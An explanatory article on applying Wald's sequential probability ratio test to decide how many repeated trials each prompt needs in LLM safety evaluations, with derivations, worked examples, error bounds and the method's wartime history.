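# Wald's sequential probability ratio test for deciding how many trials each item needs in LLM safety evaluations

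## Breach rates, thresholds and the fixed number of trials

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a statistical procedure for choosing between two hypotheses while the data are still coming in. The statistician Abraham Wald devised it during the Second World War. An early use was factory inspection, where an inspector tests articles from a batch one at a time and stops as soon as the results are clear enough to accept or reject the batch. Safety evaluations of large language models (LLMs) pose a similar problem. A model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next, so the evaluator runs the prompt many times to find out whether the model complies too often. The older alternative to Wald's test is to fix the number of runs beforehand and count the failures at the end.

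### Items, trials and breaches

An item is one prompt or scenario in a safety evaluation, which the evaluator runs repeatedly with the same model, instructions and settings. Each run is a trial. A judge, who may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the trial was a breach, meaning that the model did what the evaluation forbids. The item's breach rate, written p, is the probability that a single trial ends in a breach. Judges make mistakes that distort the measured rate, but we assume for now that every judgment is correct to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

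Evaluators can't observe p directly. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and it normally draws each one at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely candidates come up. At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so in principle the same prompt should always get the same answer, but in practice it doesn't. Clubic's *Pourquoi une IA ne répond jamais deux fois pareil* describes a September 2025 experiment in which Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one request 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, which first diverged at the 103rd token. Those answers may not differ in safety, but an evaluator can't assume that repeating a trial at temperature 0 is pointless.

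An evaluator learns very little from one trial per item. An item with a 5% breach rate passes a single trial 95% of the time, and an item with a 15% rate passes 85% of the time. Three trials are not much better, since the 15% item still passes all three 61% of the time. Anthropic says it runs several trials of each task when evaluating AI agents because results vary between trials.

### A hundred runs per prompt

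Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, measured how much safety testing can miss when each prompt is run only a few times. The method, APST, borrows from reliability engineering, where engineers stress a component repeatedly to find out how often it fails. Broadwater took about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories, and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. In the shallow condition, each model answered each prompt 3 times at temperature 0. In the deep condition, it answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

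In the shallow condition all four models scored fairly well, with average safety scores between roughly 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. In the deep condition the share of prompts without any failure fell for every model, and failures appeared in many risk categories that had shown none in the shallow condition. The number of runs alone explains some of this, since a prompt that fails 5% of the time will show no failure in three runs 86% of the time, but almost never in a hundred. The two conditions also used different scoring rubrics, which may account for part of the gap. Three runs per prompt do not bias the average over 90 prompts, but they are too few to identify the bad prompts, which an evaluator must do when each item needs its own verdict.

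Broadwater also reports an average failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0 in a preliminary study of the Gemma model, and interprets the failures as non-deterministic behaviour. The average alone can't show this, because it would be the same if one prompt in eighteen failed every time and the rest never failed. The prompts that passed three runs and then failed at least once in a hundred runs are better evidence.

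The rates depended heavily on what counted as a failure. When only harmful answers counted, Gemma failed on 5.4% of runs and GPT-OSS on 1.3%. When Broadwater also counted answers in which the model failed to refuse, Gemma's rate rose to 19.5% and GPT-OSS's to 1.7%. Counting gibberish as well raised GPT-OSS's rate to 7.8% and left Gemma's unchanged. An item therefore has a breach rate only under a particular definition of a breach, and the evaluator has to settle that definition in writing before the first trial.

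Broadwater found that estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, with little gain in precision beyond that. This range should not be taken as the number of trials an item needs, because the estimates were averaged over many prompts, and such an average steadies much sooner than the estimate for any one prompt. For a single item with a breach rate of 15%, the estimate after 50 trials still has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If an evaluator used those 50 trials to tell a 5% item from a 15% item, and classified any item with five or more breaches as a 15% item, the verdict would be wrong about 10% of the time for the 5% item and 11% of the time for the 15% item.

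Evaluators probably won't find an agreed number of trials elsewhere. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) treats a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the guidance recommends simulated conversations in which a second model plays the user, so the conversation can go differently each time the evaluator repeats it. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate, so in this report's terms each conversation is one trial and a single inappropriate reply makes it a breach. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* also lists advice to check automated judges against human experts and to report statistical uncertainty. Neither article mentions a recommended number of trials per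 item.

### A verdict and its two errors

The number of trials an item needs depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Estimating a breach rate near 5% to within two percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence, takes around 450 trials. Often nobody needs such an estimate. Anthropic's guidance mentions decisions such as whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards should ship with it, and for such decisions it may be enough to know which side of a threshold the item's breach rate falls on. Ten breaches in the first twelve trials are enough to place the rate above a 10% threshold, even though the true rate could be 60% or 95%.

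No number of trials can reliably show whether an item passes or fails if its breach rate is exactly at the threshold. The evaluator therefore chooses two rates, one on each side of the threshold. An item at the acceptable rate, p0, should pass, and an item at the unacceptable rate, p1, should fail. The rates between them form the indifference region, where the evaluator tolerates either verdict. The example throughout uses a p0 of 5% and a p1 of 15%.

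Two mistakes are then possible. A false alarm is a verdict of "above the threshold" on an item whose breach rate is p0 or lower. A missed breach is a verdict of "below the threshold" on an item whose breach rate is p1 or higher. Before the first trial, the evaluator chooses a target probability for each mistake, alpha for a false alarm and beta for a missed breach. Both are 5% in the example.

The null hypothesis is that the item is safe (p is at most p0), and the alternative is that it is unsafe (p is at least p1). A false alarm is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. A conventional significance test controls only the false-alarm rate, alpha, and with very few trials it will almost never reject the null. An evaluator who reads "no significant result" as "safe" can therefore pass nearly every item by running each one three times. The target for missed breaches prevents this because it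 requires enough trials to catch an item with a 15% breach rate 95% of the time.

### The fixed-sample plan

A fixed-sample plan sets the number of trials, n, in advance, and the evaluator analyses the results once, at the end. Besides n, the plan needs only a cutoff for the number of breaches.

Over n trials the observed share of breaches varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and for large n its distribution is close to a normal curve. To keep false alarms at alpha, the cutoff must lie z(α) standard deviations above p0, where z(α) is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability alpha (1.645 for 5%). To keep missed breaches at beta, the same cutoff must lie z(β) standard deviations below p1. Setting the two expressions for the cutoff equal and solving for n gives

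n = [ z(α) · √(p0(1 − p0)) + z(β) · √(p1(1 − p1)) ]² / (p1 − p0)²

In the example, the two square roots are 0.218 and 0.357. Multiplying their sum by 1.645 gives 0.946, dividing that by the gap of 0.10 gives 9.46, and squaring the result gives 89.5, so the plan needs about 90 trials.

The gap between the two rates has the largest effect on the number of trials because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of trials if the rest of the formula were held constant.

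Ninety trials are slightly too few, because breaches come in whole numbers and the normal curve puts the cutoff at 7.9. If the evaluator flags items with eight or more breaches, the exact binomial distribution gives false alarms on 8.1% of items at the acceptable rate. With a cutoff of nine, the evaluator misses 6.3% of items at the unacceptable rate. The smallest plan that meets both targets has 93 trials and a cutoff of nine breaches. It gives false alarms on 4.3% of items at the acceptable rate and misses just under 5% of items at the unacceptable rate.

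Running 93 trials per item adds up when a test set has dozens or hundreds of items. Broadwater counted about 1,800 tokens per run, including judging, so a set of 90 short prompts would take 8,370 runs and some 15 million tokens. Long agent tasks use far more tokens per run. Many of these trials are also wasted, because the plan gives an item that never breaches, or one that breaches nearly every time, the same 93 trials as an item in the difficult middle. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the general problem that an evaluator who fixes the sample size before the run cannot adjust it to where uncertainty remains.

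### Looking before the end

The evaluator can save trials by checking results as they arrive, and the error rates stay the same if testing stops only once the verdict is certain. On the 93-trial plan, this happens at the ninth breach or at the 85th clean trial, when too few trials remain to reach nine breaches. An item that breaches nine times in ten then needs about ten trials. An item that never breaches still needs 85, a saving of only eight, and an evaluator may expect most items to be of this sort when the model is well trained.

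The tempting form is to run a significance test after every trial and stop at the first result below 5%. Suppose the item's true breach rate is exactly 5%, so that any alarm is false. Two breaches within the first seven trials are enough for a significant result, and so are three within the first 16, or four within the first 28. Each of these events is unlikely, and at any single look the chance of a false alarm stays below 5%. But the evaluator gets many looks, and one unlucky cluster of breaches anywhere along the way ends the test for good. In a fixed-sample plan the later, cleaner trials would have diluted the cluster. Here nobody runs them. The exact binomial calculation for the example goes as follows:

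| Trials so far | Breaches that count as significant | Chance of a false alarm by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 4.4% |
| 16 | 3 | 6.9% |
| 28 | 4 | 9.1% |
| 40 | 5 | 10.7% |
| 53 | 6 | 12.0% |
| 67 | 7 | 13.1% |
| 81 | 8 | 14.1% |
| 93 | 9 | 14.7% |

By the 93rd trial, the chance of a false alarm is nearly three times the 5% the evaluator intended. Without a maximum number of trials, it would keep rising slowly towards 100%.

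The stopping rule in Epstein's *AusClinBench* (2026) has this weakness, which Epstein acknowledges. AusClinBench is a set of 142 questions on Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidises and what a doctor may bill. It tests knowledge, and its sample grows by adding new questions, whereas a safety evaluation of one item would add trials, but the statistics are similar. Epstein fixed the form of the rule before running any model. The rule compares the 95% confidence interval for the leading model's accuracy with a threshold. Models fail if the whole interval lies below the threshold and pass if it lies above. If the interval crosses the threshold, the rule requires more questions.

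By the October release, the leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, had answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The threshold was 95%, which Epstein had raised from 90% after seeing earlier results, and the interval contains both values. The rule therefore requires more questions, about 350 in all if the score held. If the model's true accuracy were 95%, each check after a new batch of questions would give the interval another chance to fall entirely above or below the threshold by luck, and the rule would then stop the test. Epstein writes that there is no pre-set maximum and that repeated looks "would inflate its error", but does not estimate by how much. The set has stayed at 142 questions, so the inflation is still hypothetical.

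Setting a maximum number of trials would not have been enough, since the table above has a maximum of 93 and still ends at 14.7%. An evaluator who wants to check the results after every trial needs a stricter standard of evidence at each check, to allow for all the other checks. Wald's test provides this by keeping a running score and stopping only when the score reaches a boundary.

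## How the test scores each trial and decides when to stop

During the Second World War, testing a new kind of ammunition could take thousands of rounds, although an experienced officer could often tell much earlier that it was far better or worse than hoped. Captain Garret L. Schuyler of the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was studying anti-aircraft fire against dive bombers and wanted a rule, written in advance, for ending such trials early. He took the problem to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, as Wojton, Medlin and colleagues recount in *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (2020).

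Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes a letter by W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, about what happened next. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman made some progress, decided that the problem needed a better mathematician, and took it to Abraham Wald. Wald first guessed that such tests might exist but would be less powerful than the ordinary ones. On the second day he phoned to say that they did exist and were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

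In 1929, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig proposed a simpler form of early stopping, in which inspectors take a small sample from a batch of goods and take a second only if the first is inconclusive. Wald's test allows a decision after every observation. He described it in a September 1943 report, which the US government classified. He published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) and collected the results in his book *Sequential Analysis* (1947). Freeman, who had been the only student in one of Wald's early courses on the subject, calls the book "surprisingly easy to read" in *Abraham Wald* (2008).

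The abstract of *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* defines a sequential test as a rule for deciding after each observation whether to accept the null hypothesis, reject it, or take another observation. For an item in a safety evaluation, the decisions are "below the threshold", "above the threshold" and "run another trial".

### The running score

Suppose an item has produced k breaches in n trials. If the trials are independent and the breach rate is p, the probability of getting those results in that order is p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), because each breach contributes a factor of p and each clean trial a factor of 1 − p. Wald's test calculates this probability twice, once with the unacceptable rate p1 and once with the acceptable rate p0, and divides the first by the second:

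likelihood ratio = (p1/p0)^k · ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n − k)

In the example, 0.15/0.05 is 3 and 0.85/0.95 is 0.895, so each breach triples the ratio and each clean trial reduces it by about a tenth. After a breach, two clean trials and another breach, the ratio is 3 × 0.895 × 0.895 × 3, or about 7.2. Those four results are about seven times as likely from an item with a 15% breach rate as from one with a 5% rate.

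It is easier to work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, since adding is simpler than multiplying and the numbers stay small. This is the log-likelihood ratio, the running score of the test:

score = k · ln(p1/p0) + (n − k) · ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

The score starts at 0. In the example, a breach adds ln 3 (1.099) and a clean trial subtracts 0.111, so it takes about ten clean trials to cancel one breach. A breach changes the score much more because breaches are rare at both rates. A breach is three times as likely at 15% as at 5%, whereas a clean trial is nearly as likely at one rate as at the other (85% against 95%) and so provides little evidence about which rate is correct.

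The size of the steps depends on how far apart the two rates are. *ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers to a question and accept the most common one. It counts only the two most common answers and tests whether the leader's true share of these is above one half. In the paper's worked illustration, the two rates are 0.5 and 0.6, so each sample multiplies the ratio by 1.2 or 0.8. The experiments use 0.5001 instead of 0.6, which makes the factors 1.0002 and 0.9998, so a single sample barely changes the score.

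The likelihood ratio only compares how well the two breach rates explain the results. A ratio of 19 does not mean the item is 95% likely to be unsafe, because that probability also depends on how common unsafe items are.

### Where the test stops

The test continues while the score lies between two stopping boundaries, which depend only on the error targets:

upper boundary = ln((1 − beta)/alpha)

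lower boundary = ln(beta/(1 − alpha))

With both target error rates at 5%, the upper boundary is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.944, and the lower boundary is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944. The next section explains how to choose alpha, beta, p0 and p1.

The threshold is 19 because a test that exactly met its targets would reach the verdict "above" on 95% of items at the unacceptable rate, p1, and on 5% of items at the acceptable rate, p0. The verdict would therefore be 19 times as likely at p1 as at p0. Under Wald's rule, the test reaches that verdict for an item only when the item's results are also at least 19 times as likely at p1 as at p0.

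This is a much stricter standard than a 5% significance test. Two breaches in the first seven trials give a significant result, but Wald's score is then 2 × 1.099 − 5 × 0.111 = 1.64, a little over half of what the verdict "above" requires.

The whole procedure for one item is short:

1. Set the score to 0.
2. Run one trial and have the judge decide whether it was a breach.
3. Add 1.099 for a breach, or subtract 0.111 for a clean trial.
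4. If the score is 2.944 or more, stop with the verdict "above the threshold". If it is −2.944 or less, stop with the verdict "below the threshold". Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose an item breaches on trials 3, 8, 9 and 14. The first two clean trials take the score to −0.222, and the breach on trial 3 raises it to 0.876. Four more clean trials lower it to 0.431. The breaches on trials 8 and 9 raise it to 2.629, just short of the upper threshold. Four clean trials then lower it to 2.184, and the breach on trial 14 raises it to 3.282, which crosses the threshold, so the test stops with the verdict "above".

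Suppose a second item breaches only once, on trial 12. After eleven clean trials its score is −1.224. The breach raises it to −0.125, which cancels nearly all the progress towards a "below" verdict. The item then needs 26 clean trials in a row to reach that verdict, and stops on trial 38 with a score of −3.017. Without the breach it would have stopped on trial 27.

### Counting breaches instead of adding scores

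The order of the results affects when the score first reaches a boundary, but the score at any moment depends only on k and n. An evaluator can therefore work out the stopping points beforehand and simply count breaches. Each of the n trials lowers the score by 0.111, except that a breach raises it by 1.099 instead, a difference of 1.210. The score after n trials is then 1.210k − 0.111n. Setting this equal to each boundary and dividing by 1.210 gives the two rules:

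stop "above" when k ≥ 2.43 + 0.092n

stop "below" when k ≤ −2.43 + 0.092n

Factory inspectors apply the same rules with a chart. Vasanthamani's *Statistical Quality Control* describes plotting the number of defective articles against the number inspected, with two parallel sloping lines for acceptance and rejection. The inspector continues while the plotted point stays between the lines. Here both lines rise by 0.092 breaches per trial, or about one breach every eleven trials.

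Because k and n are whole numbers, a table can replace the formulas:

| Breaches so far | Stop "above" if they occur within | Stop "below" on reaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27 trials |
| 1 | – | 38 trials |
| 2 | – | 49 trials |
| 3 | 6 trials | 60 trials |
| 4 | 17 trials | 70 trials |
| 5 | 27 trials | 81 trials |
| 6 | 38 trials | 92 trials |

An item needs at least three breaches to receive the verdict "above", since two add only 2.197 to the score. If the third breach comes on trial 7, the item just misses the first limit and testing continues. The verdict is then "above" if a fourth breach comes by trial 17, and "below" if none has come by trial 60. If the fourth breach comes after trial 17 but before the "below" verdict, testing continues.

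The table uses unrounded steps, and an evaluator who programs the test should use them too. An item with four breaches crosses the lower boundary on trial 70 by only 0.002, so with steps rounded to 1.099 and 0.111, the program would run one trial too many for that item.

### Why the errors stay near their targets

Like repeated significance testing, Wald's test checks the results after every trial, so it needs a proof that the chances of a false alarm do not add up in the same way. The proof considers every sequence of results that can end the test.

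The shortest sequence that ends at the upper boundary is three breaches in a row. Its probability is 0.15³, or 0.34%, at the unacceptable rate (p1) and 0.05³, or 0.0125%, at the acceptable rate (p0), so it is 27 times as likely at p1. Every sequence that ends at the upper boundary is at most one nineteenth as likely at p0 as at p1, because the test stops there only when the ratio of the two probabilities is at least 19.

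The test stops the first time the score reaches a boundary, so no two of these sequences can happen in the same run and their probabilities can simply be added. At p0 the sum is the actual probability of a false alarm, which we can call a. At p1 the sum is the probability of a correct "above" verdict. If b is the actual probability of a missed breach, that sum is at most 1 − b. Since the inequality holds for every sequence, it holds for the sums:

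a ≤ (1 − b) · alpha/(1 − beta)

For sequences that end at the lower boundary, the likelihood ratio is at most beta/(1 − alpha), and so each is at least 19 times as likely at p0 as at p1. Adding them up in the same way gives

b ≤ (1 − a) · beta/(1 − alpha)

These are Wald's inequalities, though Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* also credits the limits to George Barnard, who worked on the same problem in Britain. Neither 1 − b nor 1 − a can be more than 1, so the actual false alarm rate a is at most alpha/(1 − beta), and the actual missed breach rate b is at most beta/(1 − alpha). In the example, both upper bounds are 0.05/0.95, or 5.26%, slightly above the 5% target.

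The two errors can't both exceed their targets. Multiplying the first inequality by (1 − beta) and the second by (1 − alpha) gives

a · (1 − beta) ≤ alpha · (1 − b)

b · (1 − alpha) ≤ beta · (1 − a)

When we add these together and multiply out the brackets, a·beta and b·alpha appear with a minus sign on both sides and cancel. What remains is

a + b ≤ alpha + beta

In the example, the actual error probabilities add up to at most 10%, so if one is slightly over 5%, the other must be under 5% by at least as much.

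The argument does not depend on how many times the test checks the results, because the sum for false alarms already includes every sequence of trials that ends in a false alarm, whether after three trials or three hundred.

So far the proof covers only items whose breach rate is exactly 5% or exactly 15%. Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability*, proves that an item with a 1% rate raises no more false alarms than one with a 5% rate by running both on the same random numbers. Each trial uses one number between 0 and 1, which counts as a breach for the 5% item if it is below 0.05 and for the 1% item if it is below 0.01. Every breach of the 1% item is then also a breach of the 5% item, so the 1% item's score is never higher. If the 1% item reaches the upper boundary, the 5% item has reached it by then too. The 5% item can't have stopped at the lower boundary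 earlier, because the 1% item would have stopped there as well. Every false alarm for the 1% item is therefore matched by one for the 5% item. By the same argument in reverse, an item above 15% is missed no more often than one at exactly 15%.

Wang uses the test to certify that a model answers correctly often enough, so a high score there is a good result. Wang also sets stricter boundaries, as if each error target were half the permitted error. With a permitted error of 5%, they are at plus and minus ln 39, or 3.66. The guarantee doesn't require boundaries this strict. Boundaries at plus and minus ln 20, or 3.00, already keep each error at or below 5%, because every sequence that ends in a wrong verdict is then at most one twentieth as likely under the true rate as under the other rate. An evaluator who can't accept the extra 0.26 percentage points of error in Wald's limits can use the ln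 20 boundaries.

### Overshoot

The score moves in steps, so it rarely lands exactly on a boundary. The first item above stopped with a score of 3.282, past the boundary of 2.944. The difference of 0.338 is the overshoot.

Overshoot makes the test more accurate than its targets suggest. The proof used only the fact that the likelihood ratio is at least 19 when the test stops with the verdict "above". A score of 3.282 corresponds to a ratio of 26.6, so the sequence that produced it is only 1/26.6 as likely at p0 as at p1. It therefore adds less to the false-alarm probability than the limit of 1/19 allows.

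Wang notes that the overshoot cannot exceed a single step, since the score was still inside the boundary one trial earlier. The step that crosses the upper boundary is a breach, which adds 1.099 to the score, while the step that crosses the lower boundary is a clean trial, which subtracts 0.111. In the example, false alarms should therefore fall further below their target than missed breaches do, and an exact calculation over all stopping sequences confirms this. At a breach rate of 5%, the test gives a false alarm about 3.4% of the time, and at 15% it misses the breach about 4.8% of the time. These error rates add up to 8.2%, below the permitted 10%.

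Repeated significance testing has a false-alarm rate of 14.7% by the 93rd trial. With Wald's boundaries, the rate is 3.2% by then and rises by only about 0.2 percentage points more if testing continues without limit.

Overshoot doesn't guarantee that each error rate falls below its target. If one boundary had almost no overshoot and the other had a great deal, the error rate at the first could be slightly above its target, though still within Wald's limits. Statisticians therefore call the boundaries approximate, although the inequalities are exact.

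### Why the test always reaches a verdict

The rules set no maximum number of trials, but the probability that an item's score stays between the boundaries forever is zero. This matters because a test that never stopped would make no errors, so the limits on errors are useful only if the test ends.

The boundaries are 5.889 apart. A run of 53 clean trials lowers the score by 5.895, so it ends the test wherever the score stood at the start of the run. Divide the trials into blocks of 53. If the item's breach rate is p, each block has a probability of (1 − p)^53 of being entirely clean. At a breach rate of 5% that is 6.6%. The test can outlast a block only if the block contains at least one breach, so the probability that it outlasts m blocks is at most

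(1 − (1 − p)^53)^m

When p is less than 1, the quantity in brackets is also less than 1. Raising it to higher and higher powers brings it towards zero, so the probability that the test is still running also shrinks towards zero. When p equals 1, the item breaches every time and the test stops on the third trial.

The bound is crude because most tests end without a run of 53 clean trials. Wang's proof gives a better picture. If p is the breach rate, the score changes by an average of 1.210p − 0.111 per trial, so it tends to rise when the breach rate is above 9.2% and fall when it is below. At 15% the score rises by an average of 0.070 per trial, and at 5% it falls by 0.051. By the law of large numbers, a score with a nonzero average change must eventually leave any fixed interval. At exactly 9.2% the average change is zero, but the random steps still produce larger and larger swings in both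 directions, and one eventually takes the score past a boundary.

Both arguments assume that trials are independent and that the breach rate stays constant. Neither limits how many trials a particular item may take. When an item's breach rate is near 9.2%, its score has little or no drift towards either verdict, so it can need far more trials than an item at 5% or 15%, even though its breach rate lies in the indifference region.

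## Setting the error targets and the indifference region

Before the first trial, the evaluator chooses the error targets alpha and beta, the acceptable rate p0 and the unacceptable rate p1. So far we have used 5% for both error targets, 5% for p0 and 15% for p1, without asking whether these values are sensible. Statistics can't settle that question. Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) leaves the investigator to decide which risks of a wrong decision are tolerable. Calculation can only show how many trials each choice requires and which items the test will miss.

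### What each mistake costs

After a false alarm, someone has to read the transcripts of a harmless item, and developers may needlessly delay a release or retrain the model. A missed breach may let a model that misbehaves too often on that item reach users. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the ratio of the harm from a missed failure to the harm from a needless delay to decide how strong the evidence from an evaluation must be.

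In Wald's test, beta mainly moves the lower boundary and alpha mainly moves the upper one. If the evaluator cuts beta from 5% to 1%, the lower boundary drops from −2.944 to −4.554, and an item without any breaches needs 41 trials to pass instead of 27. The upper boundary rises only from 2.944 to 2.986. An item can still fail after three early breaches, but they must now come within five trials instead of six. If the evaluator cuts alpha to 1% and leaves beta at 5%, the upper boundary rises to 4.554 and an item needs at least five breaches to fail, while an item without any breaches still passes after 27 trials.

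A stricter limit on missed breaches means that safe items need more trials. A missed breach can only happen when the test returns the verdict "below", so a stricter limit requires more evidence for that verdict, and safe items usually receive it.

We can judge a stricter error target by comparing the trials it adds with the mistakes it prevents. Suppose nine items in ten have a breach rate of 5% and the tenth has a rate of 15%. Cutting beta from 5% to 1% adds about 30 trials to the average test of a 5% item and about 4 to that of a 15% item, which averages just over 27 per item. It prevents one missed breach for every 250 items, so it is worthwhile if avoiding a missed breach is worth more than about 6,900 trials. Cutting alpha from 5% to 1% adds only about 7 trials per item and prevents one false alarm for every 28 items, so it is worthwhile if avoiding a false alarm is worth more than about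 190 trials.

At the 1,800 tokens per run that Broadwater counted, 6,900 trials use about 12 million tokens and 190 trials about 340,000. For short prompts, both amounts probably matter less than a harmful behaviour reaching users or an expert spending an afternoon on a harmless item, so 5% may be too loose for either target. This may not hold for agent tasks that run for hours. The calculation also depends on the share of unsafe items. If only one item in a hundred is unsafe, a missed breach has to be about eleven times as harmful to justify the stricter beta. An evaluator with many items may also need stricter targets because errors accumulate across a test set.

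### Why a single threshold is not enough

If an evaluator sets a single limit, such as a breach rate of no more than 10%, no test can be right 95% of the time on both sides of it. Such a test would have to return "above" at most 5% of the time for an item at exactly 10% and at least 95% of the time for an item at 10.01%. With any fixed number of trials, the probability of each verdict changes smoothly with the breach rate, so it can't jump from 5% to 95% over a hundredth of a percentage point.

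More trials make the change steeper but never turn it into a jump. By the fixed-sample formula, an evaluator needs about 2,400 trials to tell a rate of 9% from 11%, and about 240,000 to tell 9.9% from 10.1%. The number grows without limit as the two rates approach each other. Sequential testing doesn't remove the problem, because each trial near the threshold gives almost no information about which side of it the item's rate is on.

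Wald avoided this by attaching each risk to its own value of the quantity being tested, such as the percentage of defective articles. Researchers in statistical model checking later built the same idea into software. They simulate a system many times to decide whether it has some property with at least a given probability, for instance whether a circuit works correctly in at least 99% of runs. Legay and Delahaye's overview *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), based largely on Håkan Younes's doctoral thesis, calls the interval between the two values the indifference region and centers it on the threshold. Users of the model-checking tool PRISM specify the two error targets and the distance from the threshold to either value, called delta. A threshold of 10% and a delta of 5 percentage points give the rates in our example.

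The interactive website *Hypothesis testing for statistical model checking* sorts tests by whether they can give a wrong conclusion, give no conclusion, or require a very long calculation when the true probability is close to the threshold. An evaluator who uses Wald's test with an indifference region accepts the risk of a wrong conclusion inside that region, having decided beforehand that either verdict is acceptable there.

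The error limits hold at every breach rate outside the indifference region. Wang showed, using an argument with shared random numbers, that p0 and p1 are the worst cases.

### The chance of each verdict at every breach rate

The operating characteristic curve gives the probability of the verdict "below" at each true breach rate. Wald set out a general method for finding this curve in an April 1944 memorandum, cited in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

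The derivation uses a small trick. Each trial multiplies the likelihood ratio by p1/p0 after a breach and by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) after a clean result. For an item with breach rate p, we look for a power h, other than zero, that makes the average of these multipliers exactly 1 once both are raised to that power:

p · (p1/p0)^h + (1 − p) · ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^h = 1

The likelihood ratio raised to the power h then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its average stays at 1 however long the game lasts, including at the moment when the test stops. If we ignore overshoot, the ratio at that moment is either A = (1 − beta)/alpha or B = beta/(1 − alpha). Writing L(p) for the probability of the verdict "below", we get

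L(p) · B^h + (1 − L(p)) · A^h = 1

and therefore

L(p) = (A^h − 1)/(A^h − B^h)

The exponent h is 1 at p0 and −1 at p1, so the formula gives L = 1 − alpha at p0 and L = beta at p1, as it should. At the breach rate where the score has no drift (9.2% in the example), h is 0 and the formula becomes 0/0, so L takes the limiting value ln A/(ln A − ln B).

There is usually no neat expression for h in terms of p, so it is easier to choose h first and calculate the breach rate that goes with it:

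p = [1 − ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^h] / [(p1/p0)^h − ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^h]

In the example A is 19 and B is 1/19, and the probability of "above" simplifies to 1/(1 + 19^h). Taking h = 0.5, for instance, gives a breach rate of 6.9% and a 19% probability of "above". Other values of h fill in the rest of the curve:

| True breach rate | Chance of "above" | Chance of "below" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
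| 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 7% | 20% | 80% |
| 8% | 33% | 67% |
| 9.2% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 61% | 39% |
| 12% | 82% | 18% |
| 15% | 95% | 5% |
| 20% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

These figures are approximate because the formula ignores overshoot. The exact chance of a false alarm at 5%, for example, is 3.4%. Legay and Delahaye report a similar difference for a test between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, with error targets of 20% and 10%. Wald's inequalities allow error rates of up to 22.2% and 12.5%, but 10,000 simulated tests produced rates of about 17.5% and 8.2%.

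On this curve, an item with a rate of 10%, the midpoint of the region, gets the verdict "above" 61% of the time, because the score drifts upwards at any rate over 9.2%. The test therefore leans slightly towards caution for an evaluator who treats 10% as the threshold.

Verdicts inside the region are also unstable. If an evaluator runs the test twice on an item at 8%, the two verdicts will disagree about 44% of the time. Anyone who compares two versions of a model will therefore see such items switch between pass and fail even when the model's behaviour on them hasn't changed.

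### What a narrow region costs

Bringing p0 and p1 closer together reduces this instability but requires more trials. Suppose the evaluator chooses 8% and 12% instead of 5% and 15%, with both error targets still at 5%. A breach then adds 0.405 to the score and a clean trial subtracts 0.044, so an item needs at least eight breaches to fail, and an item with no breaches needs 67 trials to pass. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 313 trials on average for an item at p0 and 278 for an item at p1, compared with about 52 and 38 in the original example. A fixed-sample plan for the 8% and 12% rates with the same error targets needs about 601.

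Stricter error targets cost much less than a narrower region. The table gives the average number of trials for an item at p0, again ignoring overshoot:

| Indifference region | Both error targets 5% | Both error targets 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 52 | 103 |
| 8% to 12% | 313 | 620 |
| 9% to 11% | 1,225 | 2,423 |

Making both errors ten times rarer roughly doubles the number of trials. Making the region five times narrower multiplies it by more than 23.

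Wang proves that this pattern holds generally. The paper defines the token complexity of certification as the lowest average token cost at which any procedure can tell a sufficiently reliable system from an insufficiently reliable one, with a given limit on errors. When the permitted error is very small, this cost is approximately

average tokens per trial × ln(1/error) / D

where D is the average amount by which one trial moves the score in the right direction. The cost therefore grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. For two nearby rates, D is approximately the square of the gap divided by 2p(1 − p), so the gap affects the cost in the same way as it does for the fixed-sample plan. The factor p(1 − p) also makes a given gap cheaper to test at low rates than near 50%. Telling 48% from 52% would take about 828 trials on average, compared with 313 for 8% and 12%.

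Wang's proof gives an upper limit on the average number of trials Wald's test needs and a lower limit on the average number any test needs. With 5% errors, the lower limit for an item at 12% in the second row of the table is 278 trials, the same as Wald's approximation. The narrow region therefore takes many trials whatever the stopping rule. The upper limit is looser, because Wang uses stricter boundaries and allows for the largest possible overshoot. For our original example, it guarantees only that an item at 5% needs no more than about 94 trials on average.

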